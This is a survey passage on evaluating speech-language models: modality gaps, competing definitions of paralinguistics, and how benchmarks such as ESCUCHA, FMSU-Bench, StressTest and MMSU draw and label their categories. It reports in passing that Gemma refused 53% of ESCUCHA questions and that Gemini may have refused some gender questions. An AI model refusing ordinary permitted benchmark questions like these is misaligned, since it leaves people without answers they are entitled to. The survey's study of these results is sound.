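The comparison is clearest when both systems use the same text model. Billa measured how often Ultravox and a cascade gave the same answers to commonsense questions, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.65 when the cascade used a different text model from Ultravox and 0.78 when it used the same one, so part of the apparent difference between listening and reading came from the text models.

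The transcript must also be accurate and well laid out. In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Omni-7B questions in three forms. The questions came from SpeechMMLU, which mostly tests knowledge, and BBH, which is mostly reasoning puzzles. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Input | SpeechMMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Original written question | 73.49 | 72.7 |
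| Recogniser's transcript | 59.23 | 67.4 |
| Spoken question | 70.24 | 59.9 |

On SpeechMMLU, speech scores 11 points higher than the recogniser's transcript, but the original text scores higher still, so the voice does not contribute those 11 points. Misheard words are unlikely to explain all of the transcript's lower score, because the word error rate was only 3.28% in a sample of 200 questions. The cascade also changes how the question and its options reach the model, and the experiment does not separate this effect from that of misheard words.

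A text model can also match a speech-language model because the speech-language model fails to use the voice, as in the *Friends* emotion test. Comparing people who hear the recordings with people who read the transcripts would help show whether the words are enough.

*ESCUCHA* (López, Ayala and colleagues, 2026) reports enough conditions to show what the transcript test can establish. The benchmark has 1,000 questions about Spanish recordings from YouTube that last between seven seconds and 85 minutes. Nine hundred are multiple-choice, and the other hundred require the model to follow a spoken instruction. The questions cover emotion, speakers and sound quality as well as content, but about half involve recognising words or phrases.

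| System | What it received | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained linguist | Audio and question | 90.10 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B | Audio and question | 74.40 |
| Whisper with Qwen3-4B | Transcript and question | 60.00 |
| Five other audio models | Audio and question | 49.20 to 52.80 |
| Qwen3-4B | Question only | 41.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Question only | 23.80 |
| Random guessing | Nothing | 23.05 |

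The text-only models received the question and any answer options, but no audio or transcript. Qwen3-4B scored 41% this way, which shows how far the wording of the questions gives away the answers. The cascade, which gives the same text model a transcript, scored 60%, so the transcript added 19 points. Gemma scored near chance, but it refused to answer 53% of the questions and each refusal counted as wrong, so its score does not show that the questions need audio.

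The cascade beat five of the six audio models, so most of them would have scored higher by transcribing the recording and answering from the text. López and colleagues interpret the remaining 14.4-point gap to Qwen3-Omni as the part of the benchmark where acoustic reasoning matters. The comparison cannot support that conclusion, because Qwen3-Omni has 30 billion parameters and the cascade's text model has only four billion. Some of the gap may therefore come from stronger text comprehension. Giving the transcripts to Qwen3-Omni would be a fairer test.

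The cascade scored 63.92% on questions about people whose speech is impaired by a stroke or by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the motor nerves, and 57.95% on questions about other speakers. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash did worse on the questions about impaired speech, scoring 36.71% against 56.06% for other speakers. The cascade's higher score may not be due to transcription, because the text-only Qwen3-4B also did about five points better on the questions about impaired speech. Those questions may be easier to guess.

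### The modality gap

When the words alone determine the answer, a model should do equally well whether it reads or hears the question. The modality gap measures how far it falls short:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{text}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{speech}}$$

Researchers disagree about which model should supply the text score. Hsu, Tian and colleagues give the spoken and written versions of a question to the same speech-language model. Cui and colleagues take the text score from the text model that the speech-language model was built from, so their gap also includes any language ability lost during speech training.

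The choice of text baseline can matter a good deal. On one set of questions in VoiceBench, the text model Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.23% on written questions. LLaMA-Omni, a speech-language model built on it, scored 59.01% on written questions and 25.93% on spoken ones. LLaMA-Omni's gap is 33.1 points when measured against its own written score and 40.3 points when measured against Llama-3.1-8B's. The difference of 7.2 points is ability that LLaMA-Omni lost even for text.

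A model can have a small gap between its written and spoken scores and still understand little. Mini-Omni, a small model, scored 26.74% on the written questions and 24.69% on the spoken ones, a gap of two points, but guessing gives 25%. The gap should therefore be reported with both scores. It also doesn't measure sensitivity to the voice itself, since a cascade with a perfect speech recogniser would have no gap and would still miss every change of tone.

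Cui and colleagues reduced the gap by making the input more like text. Their TextPro-SLM transcribes the speech and gives the text model the transcript, preceded by a single vector that summarises the voice. They also trained the text model to answer these transcripts as the original model would. The table shows the gap from the original text model in percentage points.

| System | Average of six tests | Spoken mathematics |
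|---|---|---|
| TextPro-SLM-7B | 0.7 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 3.1 | 19.7 |
| Kimi-Audio-7B | 3.5 | 29.2 |
| Whisper with Qwen2.5-7B | 4.3 | not given |

Most of the improvement over the cascade seems to come from training the text model. Replacing Whisper with the retrained recogniser, without changing the text model, reduced the average gap only from 4.3 to 3.6. The averages also hide large differences between tasks, because positive and negative gaps partly cancel out. Kimi-Audio was 22.6 points worse than its text backbone on story completion but 14.8 points better on PIQA, a test of physical common sense.

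One of the six tests, MMSU, shares its name with an unrelated benchmark by Wang and colleagues. The MMSU in this comparison is a part of VoiceBench, with 3,074 synthetic spoken questions that Chen and colleagues adapted from MMLU-Pro, a written knowledge test. A transcript is enough to answer these questions, but not the many questions about voices in the other benchmark. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 61.3% on the VoiceBench questions and 60.57% on the other benchmark, and a reader who saw both scores labeled "MMSU" could easily mistake them for two runs of one test.

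The gap grows when a question requires several steps of reasoning. On college mathematics, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 32.6 points below its text backbone, and even TextPro-SLM scored 10.9 points below. Hsu, Tian and colleagues found the same model's largest gap in puzzles that require following a chain of claims about who is lying. It solved 89.6% of them in writing and 52.0% in speech, but it scored 58.0% on navigation puzzles in both.

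Poor recognition does not fully explain this, because the words do seem to reach the text backbone. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) found that such models form an internal transcript and predictions of the next word. Hsu, Tian and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Omni's representations of spoken and written questions became similar in its middle layers. The representations then diverged in the last layers, where the model determines its answer.

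One likely cause is the length of the speech sequence. In those last layers, the model typically spread its attention over 3.7 times as many tokens for a spoken question as for a written one. Compressing the speech corrected some but not all of the answers that were wrong only when the question was spoken.

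## Paralinguistic information: manner, speaker and surroundings

The term "paralinguistic" is older than speech-language models, and it originally covered much less than it does in most benchmarks.

In *Paralanguage* (1958), the American linguist George Trager set out an influential scheme that drew on research into filmed and taped psychotherapy interviews. He began with voice set, the background of a person's speech, which comes from the speaker's body and physical setting. Listeners use it to infer sex, age, health, mood and location. Against this background Trager placed voice qualities, such as tempo, pitch range and slurred or precise articulation, and vocalizations, such as laughing, whispering and "uh-huh". He counted only voice qualities and vocalizations as paralanguage, which excluded age, location and mood, though a modern reader might expect mood to be included.

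The boundary of paralanguage was unclear from the start, since Trager's summary lists voice set under paralanguage after all. Trager presented the scheme as a first approximation and published again on paralanguage in 1960 and on its typology in 1961, but others treated the scheme as complete. In his survey *Paralinguistics*, the British linguist David Crystal quotes a researcher who thought that whatever the scheme left out was not paralanguage. In *Paralinguistic Behavior as Continuity*, Crystal (1976) complained that the word had become a cover term for a "miscellany of unanalyzed phenomena".

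David Abercrombie, a phonetician at the University of Edinburgh, distinguished signals from indices. An index is a sign that reveals something about its source whether or not anybody intends it, as smoke reveals a fire. Features of a voice that reveal the speaker's identity, sex, age, health or social status are indexical. Abercrombie reserved "paralinguistic" for communicative behaviour that forms part of a conversation, including nods and gestures as well as sounds.

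John Laver's *Principles of Phonetics* (1994) divides speech into layers. As the University of Stuttgart's *Voice quality* summarizes them, the linguistic layer carries the text of an utterance. The paralinguistic layer carries the speaker's current emotion and attitude and helps people take turns. The extralinguistic layer identifies the speaker and indicates their sex and age. Paralinguistic features communicate, partly through conventions that people have to learn, while extralinguistic features only inform. For example, an English-speaking man who mimics another man in falsetto is accusing him of effeminacy, but in Tzeltal, a language of Mexico, a falsetto greeting shows respect. Paralinguistic features such as sighs also lack the double structure of language, in which meaningless sounds combine into meaningful words.

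Some linguists defined the category even more narrowly. Brown's *Paralinguistic features* limits it to whatever helps express a speaker's attitude, leaving out word stress and the structure of intonation. Speech technology researchers use the term more broadly. *ParaLBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for speech encoders, defines paralinguistics as the study of all information in speech other than the text, including emotion, age, gender and health. Laver would have called age and gender extralinguistic. The broad usage also appears in phonetics, where the thesis *Perception, Analysis and Synthesis of Speaker Age* (2006) calls age a paralinguistic feature. Levi and Pisoni note that researchers use "paralinguistic", "extralinguistic" and "indexical" for the same information. A "paralinguistic" score can therefore cover a model's grasp of sarcasm, its ability to guess a caller's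 age, or both.

### Traits, style, events and surroundings

Paralinguistic scores are easier to interpret when the category is split into four parts. For example, an older man with a Scottish accent might sigh and say "You finished the report" slowly and flatly while a kettle boils in an echoing kitchen.

| | In the example | How long it lasts | Can the speaker control it? | Does it communicate? |
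|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker traits | Older man, Scottish accent | Years or a lifetime | Little, except by disguise or practice | Usually only informs |
| Speaking style | Slow, flat delivery | A phrase to a whole conversation | Largely, though emotion leaks out | Often |
| Vocal events | The sigh | Less than a second to several seconds | Anywhere from not at all to fully | Sometimes |
| Acoustic context | Kettle, echo | A moment to the whole recording | Not with the voice | No, but it can inform |

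These values are typical, and some properties don't fit them well. A head cold lasts about a week, so it changes faster than a trait, but the speaker cannot switch it off like a sarcastic tone. Accent is a lasting trait for most people, but some speakers change theirs depending on who they are talking to, and the University of Stuttgart's summary puts regional dialect in Laver's paralinguistic layer. Karpiński (2013), in *The Boundaries of Language*, recommends relying more on continua than on yes-or-no categories and separating properties of the speaker from properties of the sound.

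Traits and style are hard to separate because a recording contains only their combined effect. A harsh voice may belong to an irritated speaker or to somebody who always sounds harsh. A friend who knows the speaker's usual voice can hear the difference, but a stranger has to guess from the situation and from how irritated people in that culture normally sound. Benchmarks usually give the model one short clip and no earlier sample of the voice, so it has to guess as a stranger would. The label "high-pitched" is also ambiguous, because it depends on whether the annotator compares the speaker with everyone or with similar speakers. A voice at 170 hertz, for example, is high for a typical man and low for a typical woman.

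Vocal events vary most in how much speakers control them and in what they mean. People cough because they have a cold, but they also cough to express doubt, and the two coughs may sound much alike. Other events are almost words. Trager observed that "uh-huh" (yes) and "uh-uh" (no) differ only in that the throat closes in the middle of "uh-uh". Detecting a vocal event is therefore a different task from deciding whether it meant anything.

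Acoustic context differs from the rest because the speaker does not produce it. An engineer could record the man in a silent studio and add the kettle and the echo afterwards without changing the man or his delivery. Background sound can still matter to a reply, as when a smoke alarm is sounding, and it can affect the voice, since people talk louder in noisy places. But a model that recognises the kettle has not shown that it can tell anything about the man. Trager's voice set already included the physical setting, as part of the background that an analyst describes before turning to paralanguage.

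### What counts as the right answer

Many paralinguistic properties have no standard that most listeners accept, as they do for the spelling of a word. The label in the answer key may be a record, an instruction to an actor or somebody's opinion.

A dataset may record a speaker's age from their date of birth or from listeners' estimates of how old the voice sounds. The two can differ, as the experiment by Sorokowski and colleagues showed. A model's score measures accuracy if the labels are real ages, but agreement with listeners if they are perceived ages. In the second case, a model that correctly identifies a youthful-sounding man as 60 is marked wrong. Age bands also introduce arbitrary boundaries. If one band covers ages 13 to 18 and the next covers 19 to 35, a speaker changes category on their 19th birthday even though their voice has not changed.

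Even the speaker's own account may not settle which emotion a recording expresses. In acted recordings, the label is usually the emotion the actor was told to portray, which listeners may not hear. In natural recordings, the label usually comes from annotators, who may disagree because the speaker feels two things at once or because one annotator calls "annoyed" what another calls "tired". Majority voting hides this disagreement, because a clip that three of five annotators call angry gets the same label as one that all five call angry. A model that answers "sad" on the first clip is marked wrong, even though it may agree with the other two annotators.

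The rate at which annotators agree can be misleading as well. Suppose two annotators each call 80% of clips neutral and 20% angry. If they assigned the labels at random, they would still agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of clips. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If $p_e$ is 0.68, annotators who agree on 84% of the clips have a kappa of $(0.84-0.68)/(1-0.68) = 0.5$, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Raw agreement is therefore hard to interpret without the distribution of labels, which determines $p_e$.

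Accent labels sort continuous variation into discrete categories. Somebody who grew up in Glasgow and has lived in Toronto for twenty years may have features of both accents, but the answer key allows only one label. The choice of labels also determines how hard the task is. Telling a North American accent from an English one is much easier than telling a Toronto accent from a Buffalo one, though both test accent recognition.

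Descriptions of voice quality need shared definitions. The GRBAS system, one of the methods the University of Stuttgart describes for assessing hoarse voices, grades each quality from 0 to 3. In one study, six phoneticians heard taped examples before rating 48 American and German speakers. Their agreement was statistically significant on most of nine voice-quality scales, which shows only that it was better than chance. Annotators who receive only the word "grainy" have less guidance than these phoneticians had.

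### FMSU-Bench and its labels

FMSU-Bench, published in May 2026, shows how developers now produce such labels in large numbers. The benchmark, described in *Towards Fine-Grained Multi-Dimensional Speech Understanding* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), covers 14 attributes with 24,074 items, about half in Chinese and half in English. Thirteen of the attributes are tested with multiple-choice questions. For the other, the model transcribes the clip and marks where events such as laughter occur. The benchmark uses "paralinguistic" only for these events and lists background sound and room acoustics separately.

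Most of the speech comes from films and television. Much of it must be scripted and acted, although Li and colleagues call it spontaneous. A 30-year-old actor may be playing a teenager, and may not feel the sorrow the character expresses, so the benchmark's questions ask for the speaker's perceived age rather than the real one. To cover rarer events and accents, the team added clips from existing datasets, including recordings of Cantonese, Sichuanese and Wu Chinese. Cantonese and Wu differ from Mandarin in vocabulary and grammar as well as pronunciation, so a model may be able to answer some questions about "accent" from the words.

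Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, did most of the labelling in two stages. It first received five to six minutes of audio with a speech recogniser's transcript, timestamps and speaker labels. It corrected these and described the situation, the background sound and the room. The team then cut the audio into single utterances, and Gemini labelled each for gender, age, accent, pitch, speaking rate, rhythm, voice texture, emotion, tone and vocal events, using its description of the scene as context. An emotion label can therefore depend on events minutes earlier in the plot, which the tested model never hears.

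Other models then checked some of the labels, and the team discarded clips on which those models disagreed with Gemini. These checks are much coarser than the questions. The right-hand column gives two options from the sample question for each attribute.

| Attribute | What the other model checked | Two of the options |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Positive or negative | Defensive and exasperated; defensive yet deeply sorrowful |
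| Pitch | Level | Low and fairly flat; low with severe fluctuations |
| Speaking rate | Level | Medium and even; medium but slowing down |
| Vocal events | Present or absent | Breathing; sighing |
| Tone | Nothing | Bewildered and inquiring; doubtful and questioning |
| Voice texture | Nothing | Full with a slight grain; full and exceptionally clear |

In every row, both options would have passed the check. Agreement that a voice sounds negative does not establish whether it is exasperated or sorrowful. The team could also have used software to measure pitch and speed directly, but instead checked them by comparing Gemini's judgement with that of Step-Audio-R1, which can also mishear.

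The fine distinctions thus depend on human judgment. For the benchmark, Li and colleagues kept only clips of at least three seconds with a transcription error rate below 10%, and two experts independently reviewed each label. The team kept an item if both experts accepted its label and dropped it if only one wanted a change. If both changed the label, a third expert kept the item only when the two corrections had the same meaning.

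This procedure can remove many errors. Suppose 20% of Gemini's labels for an attribute are wrong, and each expert accepts 30% of the wrong labels and 90% of the right ones. If the experts' mistakes are independent, the share of wrong labels among those both accept is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.3^2}{0.2 \times 0.3^2 + 0.8 \times 0.9^2} \approx 2.7\%$$

If both experts always make the same mistakes, the share is 7.7%. They are likely to share mistakes when both start from the same suggestion, since "exasperated" may sound right to anyone who has just read it. Li and colleagues don't report how often the experts agreed or how many labels they changed. An agreement rate for the finished benchmark would not help, because the team had already removed the items the experts disagreed on. Removing those items also discarded voices that are truly ambiguous, which makes the benchmark cleaner than real speech.

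### Results by attribute

Li and colleagues tested 12 models, including their own FM-Speech, which they made by training Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni on 2.3 million recordings labelled by the same process. The table shows the average of the Chinese and English results, in percent, and groups the attributes by the distinctions above. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall average. Its background sound figure is calculated from that average.

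| Attribute | Gemini 3.1 Pro | FM-Speech | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Speaker traits:* gender | 86 | 99 | 99 |
| Age | 64 | 77 | 68 |
| Accent | 79 | 79 | 61 |
| *Speaking style:* pitch | 71 | 67 | 71 |
| Speaking rate | 71 | 63 | 75 |
| Rhythm | 90 | 77 | 80 |
| Emotion | 72 | 63 | 65 |
| Tone | 61 | 63 | 57 |
| *Trait or style:* voice texture | 72 | 64 | 64 |
| *Vocal events:* which event | 67 | 79 | 62 |
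| Transcript with events | 66 | 78 | 57 |
| *Acoustic context:* background sound | about 65 | 61 | 59 |
| Room or place | 80 | 74 | 72 |
| *Mostly meaning:* likely situation | 94 | 76 | 80 |
| All 14 | 74.0 | 72.8 | 69.4 |

Scores differ almost as much within a group as between groups. Qwen3-Omni is nearly perfect on gender but misses about a third of the questions on age, so a single score for speaker traits would not describe its performance on either. Gemini's lower score on gender may reflect refusals as well as mistakes.

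Li and colleagues conclude that models are good at tasks where the words help and weak at hearing fine acoustic detail. The high scores for inferring the situation support this, because a transcript can be enough to infer that "a character is explaining the futility of escape". The rhythm result fits less well, since Gemini gets 90% of those questions right even though rhythm is a property of the sound. The low scores on tone may partly reflect distinctions that people might not reliably hear either, such as that between a bewildered inquiring tone and a doubtful questioning one. Without a score for human listeners, we can't tell how many of the missing 39 points are due to the model's limitations.

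The score for transcripts with events mixes two abilities that this benchmark otherwise separates. It is

$$\mathrm{PATA} = 0.5 \times \max(0,\,1-\mathrm{ERR}) + 0.5 \times F1$$

where ERR is the rate of transcription errors, by word in English and by character in Chinese, and $F1$ measures whether the model marks the right events in the right places without inventing others. A model that transcribes every word and finds none of the events scores 50%. Qwen3-Omni's 53.4% in English could therefore come from excellent transcription and almost no recognition of events, or from moderate success at both.

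### When a model writes the answer key

Gemini 2.5 Pro made it practical to label 14 attributes in millions of clips. But if the experts missed some of its errors, those errors are in the answer key, and models that make the same ones gain an advantage. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the questions and answer options, including options designed to match the words instead of the voice.

The results show some sign of such an advantage. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same generation as the labelling model, averages 69.0% overall, five points below the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yet it beats all 11 other models on voice texture in both languages, and it leads the next model by 12 points on tone in Chinese. No second model had checked the labels for either attribute. On tone in English, Gemini 2.5 Flash comes second to FM-Speech, which was trained on Gemini 2.5 Pro's labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash may be good at recognising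 voice texture and tone, but sharing the labelling model's habits would produce the same pattern.

Training raised FM-Speech's score on age from 68% to 77% and on accent from 61% to 79%. Similarly, the model may have become better at recognising both, or it may have learned where Gemini 2.5 Pro tends to set the boundary between a teenager and a young adult. Exposure to the labels does not guarantee a gain. A version of Qwen3-Omni trained only on complete descriptions covering all 14 attributes scored 67.8%, less than before training. The successful version was also trained on multiple-choice questions, but its score on speaking rate in Chinese still fell by 23 points.

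FM-Speech answers with a full description instead of choosing an option, so Gemini 2.5 Pro also matched each description to the nearest option. People agreed with its choices in 96% of 500 spot checks, the only rate of agreement with human judgement that Li and colleagues give. This shows that Gemini can match two descriptions, but not that either of them fits the voice. To test that, listeners would have to label a sample of the clips without seeing Gemini's answers.

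## Where the boundaries are disputed and how taxonomies draw them

Pitch can distinguish one word from another, turn a claim into a question or reveal that the speaker is angry. The rest of prosody can likewise be part of the language or express the speaker's feelings. A pause may signal hesitation, but in "the student said the teacher finished the report", pauses before and after "said the teacher" mean that the student finished it. Evaluators who want separate scores for words, meaning and voice have to decide which score a question about such a cue counts towards, and they have decided differently.

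Two criteria help with these cases. The first is whether the cue belongs to a conventional system of contrasts, as the sounds *p* and *b* do in English. The second is whether it changes what the speaker asserts, which we can check by looking for a situation in which the sentence would be true with one version of the cue and false with the other.

The linguist D. Robert Ladd uses a form of the first criterion in *Intonational Phonology* (2008) to separate linguistic from paralinguistic intonation. Linguistic intonation consists of distinct categories, while paralinguistic cues vary by degree and what they express varies with them. For example, the louder a voice gets, the more excitement it suggests.

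### Five hard cases

Mandarin lexical tone is the easiest of the five. *Mǎi*, with a low, dipping pitch, means "buy", and *mài*, with a falling pitch, means "sell". An intermediate pitch does not produce an intermediate meaning, and swapping the tones can make a true sentence false. Tone is therefore linguistic content, although pitch is also a cue to emotion. A recogniser that confuses the two words writes the wrong character, so the ordinary error rate already counts the mistake. Tone does complicate tests of pitch itself. FMSU-Bench includes questions about how much the pitch fluctuates in Chinese and English clips, and some of the fluctuation in the Chinese clips comes from the words.

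Rising intonation can turn "you finished the report" into a question. The content of the claim stays the same, but the speaker no longer asserts it, so they cannot be wrong about it. The contrast is also fairly conventional. For MMSU, Wang and colleagues distinguish four English patterns: rising, falling, rising-falling and falling-rising. But a rise does not always mean the same thing. In one MMSU sample item, a speaker says "They loved it?" with rising pitch, and the correct answer is that they are expressing doubt. Many Australians and New Zealanders also end plain statements with a rise, so a listener may need to recognise the accent before deciding whether the sentence is a question.

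Stress is harder to classify. In "I didn't say she took it", stress on "she" implies that the speaker accused somebody else, while stress on "say" implies that the speaker merely hinted that she took it. Either way, the sentence is true as long as the speaker did not say that she took it, so the stress changes only the implication. In a sentence with "only", stress can also change whether the sentence is true. Suppose a woman sent Anna a report and a letter, and sent nobody else anything. "She only sent the report to ANNA" is then true, but "she only sent the REPORT to Anna" is false.

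Ladd's distinction also separates the position of stress, which is a choice between distinct alternatives, from its strength, which varies by degree. Extra force may express impatience. *StressTest* (Yosha, Maimon and Adi, 2025) summarises two views of sentence stress that Ladd describes. On the phonological view, syntax determines a default stress pattern that is not tied to meaning. On the semantic view, stress depends on the context and marks what the speaker wants to contrast, emphasise or present as new. A test designer therefore has reason to count ordinary stress as linguistic content on the first view and as meaning on the second.

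Sarcasm can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so it affects meaning more than stress usually does. But English has no tone of voice that marks sarcasm as consistently as Mandarin tones distinguish words. Speakers may slow down, flatten their pitch or exaggerate it. They may also praise a report in an ordinary voice and rely on the listener to know that half of it is missing. A model can therefore miss sarcasm because it fails to detect vocal cues or because it fails to use the context.

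Accent is a speaker trait that does not change what a speaker asserts, and it is more a different version of a language's sound system than a contrast within that system. But recognizing words correctly can depend on it. Many people in the American South pronounce "pin" and "pen" alike, so a listener who hears "pin" from one of them has to consider both words.

| Cue | Part of a conventional system of contrasts? | Changes what the speaker asserts? | Where it fits |
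|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin tone | Yes | Yes | Linguistic content |
| Question rise | Mostly | Yes, the speaker asks instead | Linguistic content with an effect on meaning |
| Stress | Its position, but not its strength | Usually only what the speaker implies | Meaning conveyed by prosody |
| Sarcasm | No | It reverses what the speaker means | Meaning inferred from voice and context |
| Accent | It is a variant of the whole system | No | Speaker trait that affects word recognition |

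### StressTest, a benchmark in two categories

For StressTest, Yosha and colleagues had annotators fluent in English write sentences with at least two possible meanings, depending on stress. At least one other annotator checked each sentence, and a professional actor then recorded it using two or more stress patterns. Because the words stay the same, a reader of the transcript cannot tell which meaning the actor intended.

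A companion set, StressPresso, uses existing recordings of four speakers. Annotators had to work out the meaning from the recordings, so the labels are less certain. The researchers chose only emotionally neutral recordings to keep emotion separate from stress.

The benchmark has two tasks. In stress detection, the model receives the recording with a correct transcript and names the stressed words. In stress reasoning, it hears the recording and chooses between two interpretations, so guessing gives 50%. The detection score is

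$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of the words named by the model that really are stressed, and $R$ is the share of the stressed words that it names. The table gives results on StressTest for models from 2024 and 2025, with both scores out of 100.

| System | What it received | Detection ($F_1$) | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Recording | not given | 92.6 |
| GPT-4o | Transcript with stressed words marked | not needed | 86.2 |
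| StresSLM | Recording | 86.9 | 86.2 |
| WhiStress with GPT-4o | Recording | 88.3 | 83.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Recording | 48.5 | 77.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Transcript with stressed words marked | not needed | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o-audio | Recording | 46.1 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | Recording | 46.2 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | Recording | 33.1 | 53.2 |

For the human figure, three people judged each recording in a sample of 100, and their majority vote was right 96% of the time. WhiStress is a specialised system that transcribes speech and marks the stressed words.

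The rows for the text models show why a low reasoning score is ambiguous. Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong meaning for more than a quarter of the sentences even though its transcripts marked the words the actor had stressed, so its errors are failures to understand what the stress implied. GPT-4o with marked transcripts scored about 17 points higher than GPT-4o-audio with recordings. If the two models have similar language ability, most of that difference comes from GPT-4o-audio failing to hear the stress or to use it.

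Gemini-2.5-Pro was much better at choosing the meaning than at naming the stressed words. It found 75% of the stressed words, but only 36% of the words it named were stressed. Yosha and colleagues suggest that the two answer options make choosing the meaning easier. If one interpretation requires stress on "she" and the other on "say", the model only has to compare those two words.

Training can also improve one ability without the other. StresSLM is a version of Qwen2-Audio-7B trained on about 17,000 synthetic recordings. When the researchers left out the detection exercises, the detection score fell from 89.3 to 59.9, while the reasoning score rose slightly, from 83.0% to 84.4%. A version trained without exercises that asked it to explain the meaning before answering scored 90.5 on detection but only 78.4% on reasoning. The drop in detection may partly reflect how the model reports stress,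 since it still found 86% of the stressed words but also named many unstressed ones.

The question format can also change how models rank. When models had to explain their answers freely instead of choosing from options, and a text model rated the explanations from 1 to 5, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 3.82 on StressTest and StresSLM scored 3.70, although StresSLM had done better on the multiple-choice questions. On StressPresso, which has more varied voices, StresSLM led by 3.83 to 3.29.

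A single "prosody" score for StressTest would combine hearing with language understanding. Classifying the whole benchmark as paralinguistic would also hide that better text comprehension can raise the score.

### SUPERB and its successors

Yang, Chi and colleagues (2021) introduced one of the most widely copied schemes, *SUPERB*, before most speech-language models existed. They compared speech encoders by freezing each one and training a small additional network for each task. Their ten tasks cover what they call four aspects of speech.

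| Aspect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Content | Recognising speech sounds, transcribing words, spotting keywords, finding a spoken phrase in a collection of recordings |
| Speaker | Identifying a speaker, checking whether two recordings have the same speaker, working out who speaks when |
| Semantics | Classifying the intent of a command, picking out details such as a departure city |
| Paralinguistics | Recognising emotion |

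The paralinguistics category has one task with four possible answers: neutral, happy, sad and angry. A high score is not evidence that an encoder represents sarcasm or speaking rate.

SUPERB's semantics category also measures abilities unrelated to meaning. In slot filling, the task of picking out details, the system has to write each detail correctly as well as label it, so transcription errors lower the score. The training recordings have American accents and the test recordings have other accents, so an encoder can also score badly because it handles unfamiliar accents poorly. *SUPERB-SG* (2022), which added harder semantic and generative tasks, makes a different criticism, that most of the original tasks are simple classification or need only shallow semantics. Choi and colleagues found that word counts alone can classify every command in Fluent Speech Commands, the dataset SUPERB uses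 for intents, which supports this criticism.

Later papers changed the labels without changing the tasks. Yang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models*, tested more encoders on the original ten tasks and the five from SUPERB-SG, and used emotion recognition as their example of "prosody" rather than "paralinguistics". *Towards Robust Speech Representation Learning for Thousands of Languages* (2024) keeps the label "paralinguistics" for emotion but divides content into recognition and detection. An encoder could have the same emotion score under either name, but "prosody" misleadingly suggests a test of only pitch and rhythm, when a classifier may also recognise emotion from a laugh, voice quality or the words.

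The Dynamic-SUPERB series adapted this approach to models that follow instructions, beginning with 55 tasks. *Dynamic-SUPERB Phase-2* (2024) has 180 tasks and sorts them into several levels of nested categories. Recognising a speaker's age, for example, falls under speech → speaker and language → speaker → speaker characteristics. Gender recognition has the same path, and checking a speaker's identity differs only at the last level. The taxonomy therefore separates a speaker's age from emotion, although many other benchmarks call both paralinguistic. Readers can also choose between a broad speaker score and a narrower one for age and gender.

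### The hierarchy in MMSU

Wang and colleagues first divide MMSU's 47 tasks into perception tasks, which require identifying what is in the recording, and reasoning tasks, which require inferring what follows from it. They divide each category into linguistics and paralinguistics, then split linguistics into semantics and phonology, and paralinguistics into speaker traits and speaking style. This gives eight groups.

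| | Perception | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | 635 questions, 6 tasks | 1,108 questions, 10 tasks |
| Phonology | 935 questions, 9 tasks | 977 questions, 10 tasks |
| Speaking style | 552 questions, 5 tasks | 226 questions, 2 tasks |
| Speaker traits | 458 questions, 4 tasks | 109 questions, 1 task |

The table follows the definitions in the paper's main text, where traits include identity and style includes emotion, pitch and speed. The paper's question counts reverse these labels, with the 552 and 226 questions under traits and the others under style. The appendix also lists emotion and pitch under traits, and age and gender under style. Each task has roughly 90 to 120 questions, so 552 questions fit the five perception tasks on style but not the four on traits, which confirms that the labels were mixed up. Anyone who reports MMSU scores for traits and style separately should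 check which tasks went into each.

The names of the larger groups also don't reliably describe their contents. Only one of the six perception tasks under semantics, classifying utterances as promises, requests and so on, clearly concerns meaning. The others are choosing the correct transcript, estimating how long somebody speaks, counting turns in a dialogue, detecting disfluencies and recognising sounds such as coughs. In the sample transcript question, the wrong options are paraphrases with nearly the same meaning as the right one, so a model needs the sentence's exact words, not only its meaning, to answer.

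The phonological reasoning tasks include idioms and words with several meanings. One item asks what "put this project on ice" means, and another asks what "trip" means in "She tripped over the rug and fell". A transcript is enough to answer both, which may help explain why Gemini-1.5-Pro scored 83.46% on phonological reasoning but only 53.60% on phonological perception. Four of the ten tasks, those on stress, intonation, pauses and drawn-out sounds, do depend directly on prosody. One item asks what the stress implies in "I didn't say HE stole it", which is almost the same sentence as the stress example above.

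MMSU does not test lexical tone, even though Wang and colleagues include tone in their definition of phonology. Its accent task covers 13 varieties of English.

### Aspects, objectives and levels

De Seyssel and Dhekane allow a task to belong to several categories at once. They list seven aspects that an evaluation can measure:

- linguistic form
- understanding and reasoning
- indexical information, meaning lasting traits such as voice, accent and language
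- paralinguistic information, meaning how somebody speaks
- acoustic fidelity, or the technical quality of the signal
- codec reconstruction, or how well sound survives compression
- aesthetic quality, or how natural and pleasant listeners find the sound

The taxonomy classifies prosody by function, which fits prosody's double role. ProsAudit, which tests whether a model prefers well-formed prosody, counts as linguistic. EmphAssess, which tests whether a model keeps the emphasis on the right word when it paraphrases or translates a spoken sentence, counts as both linguistic and paralinguistic. StressTest's reasoning task counts as understanding and paralinguistic, but its detection task counts only as paralinguistic. This seems inconsistent with the classification of EmphAssess, since the detection task and EmphAssess both depend on finding the emphasised word.

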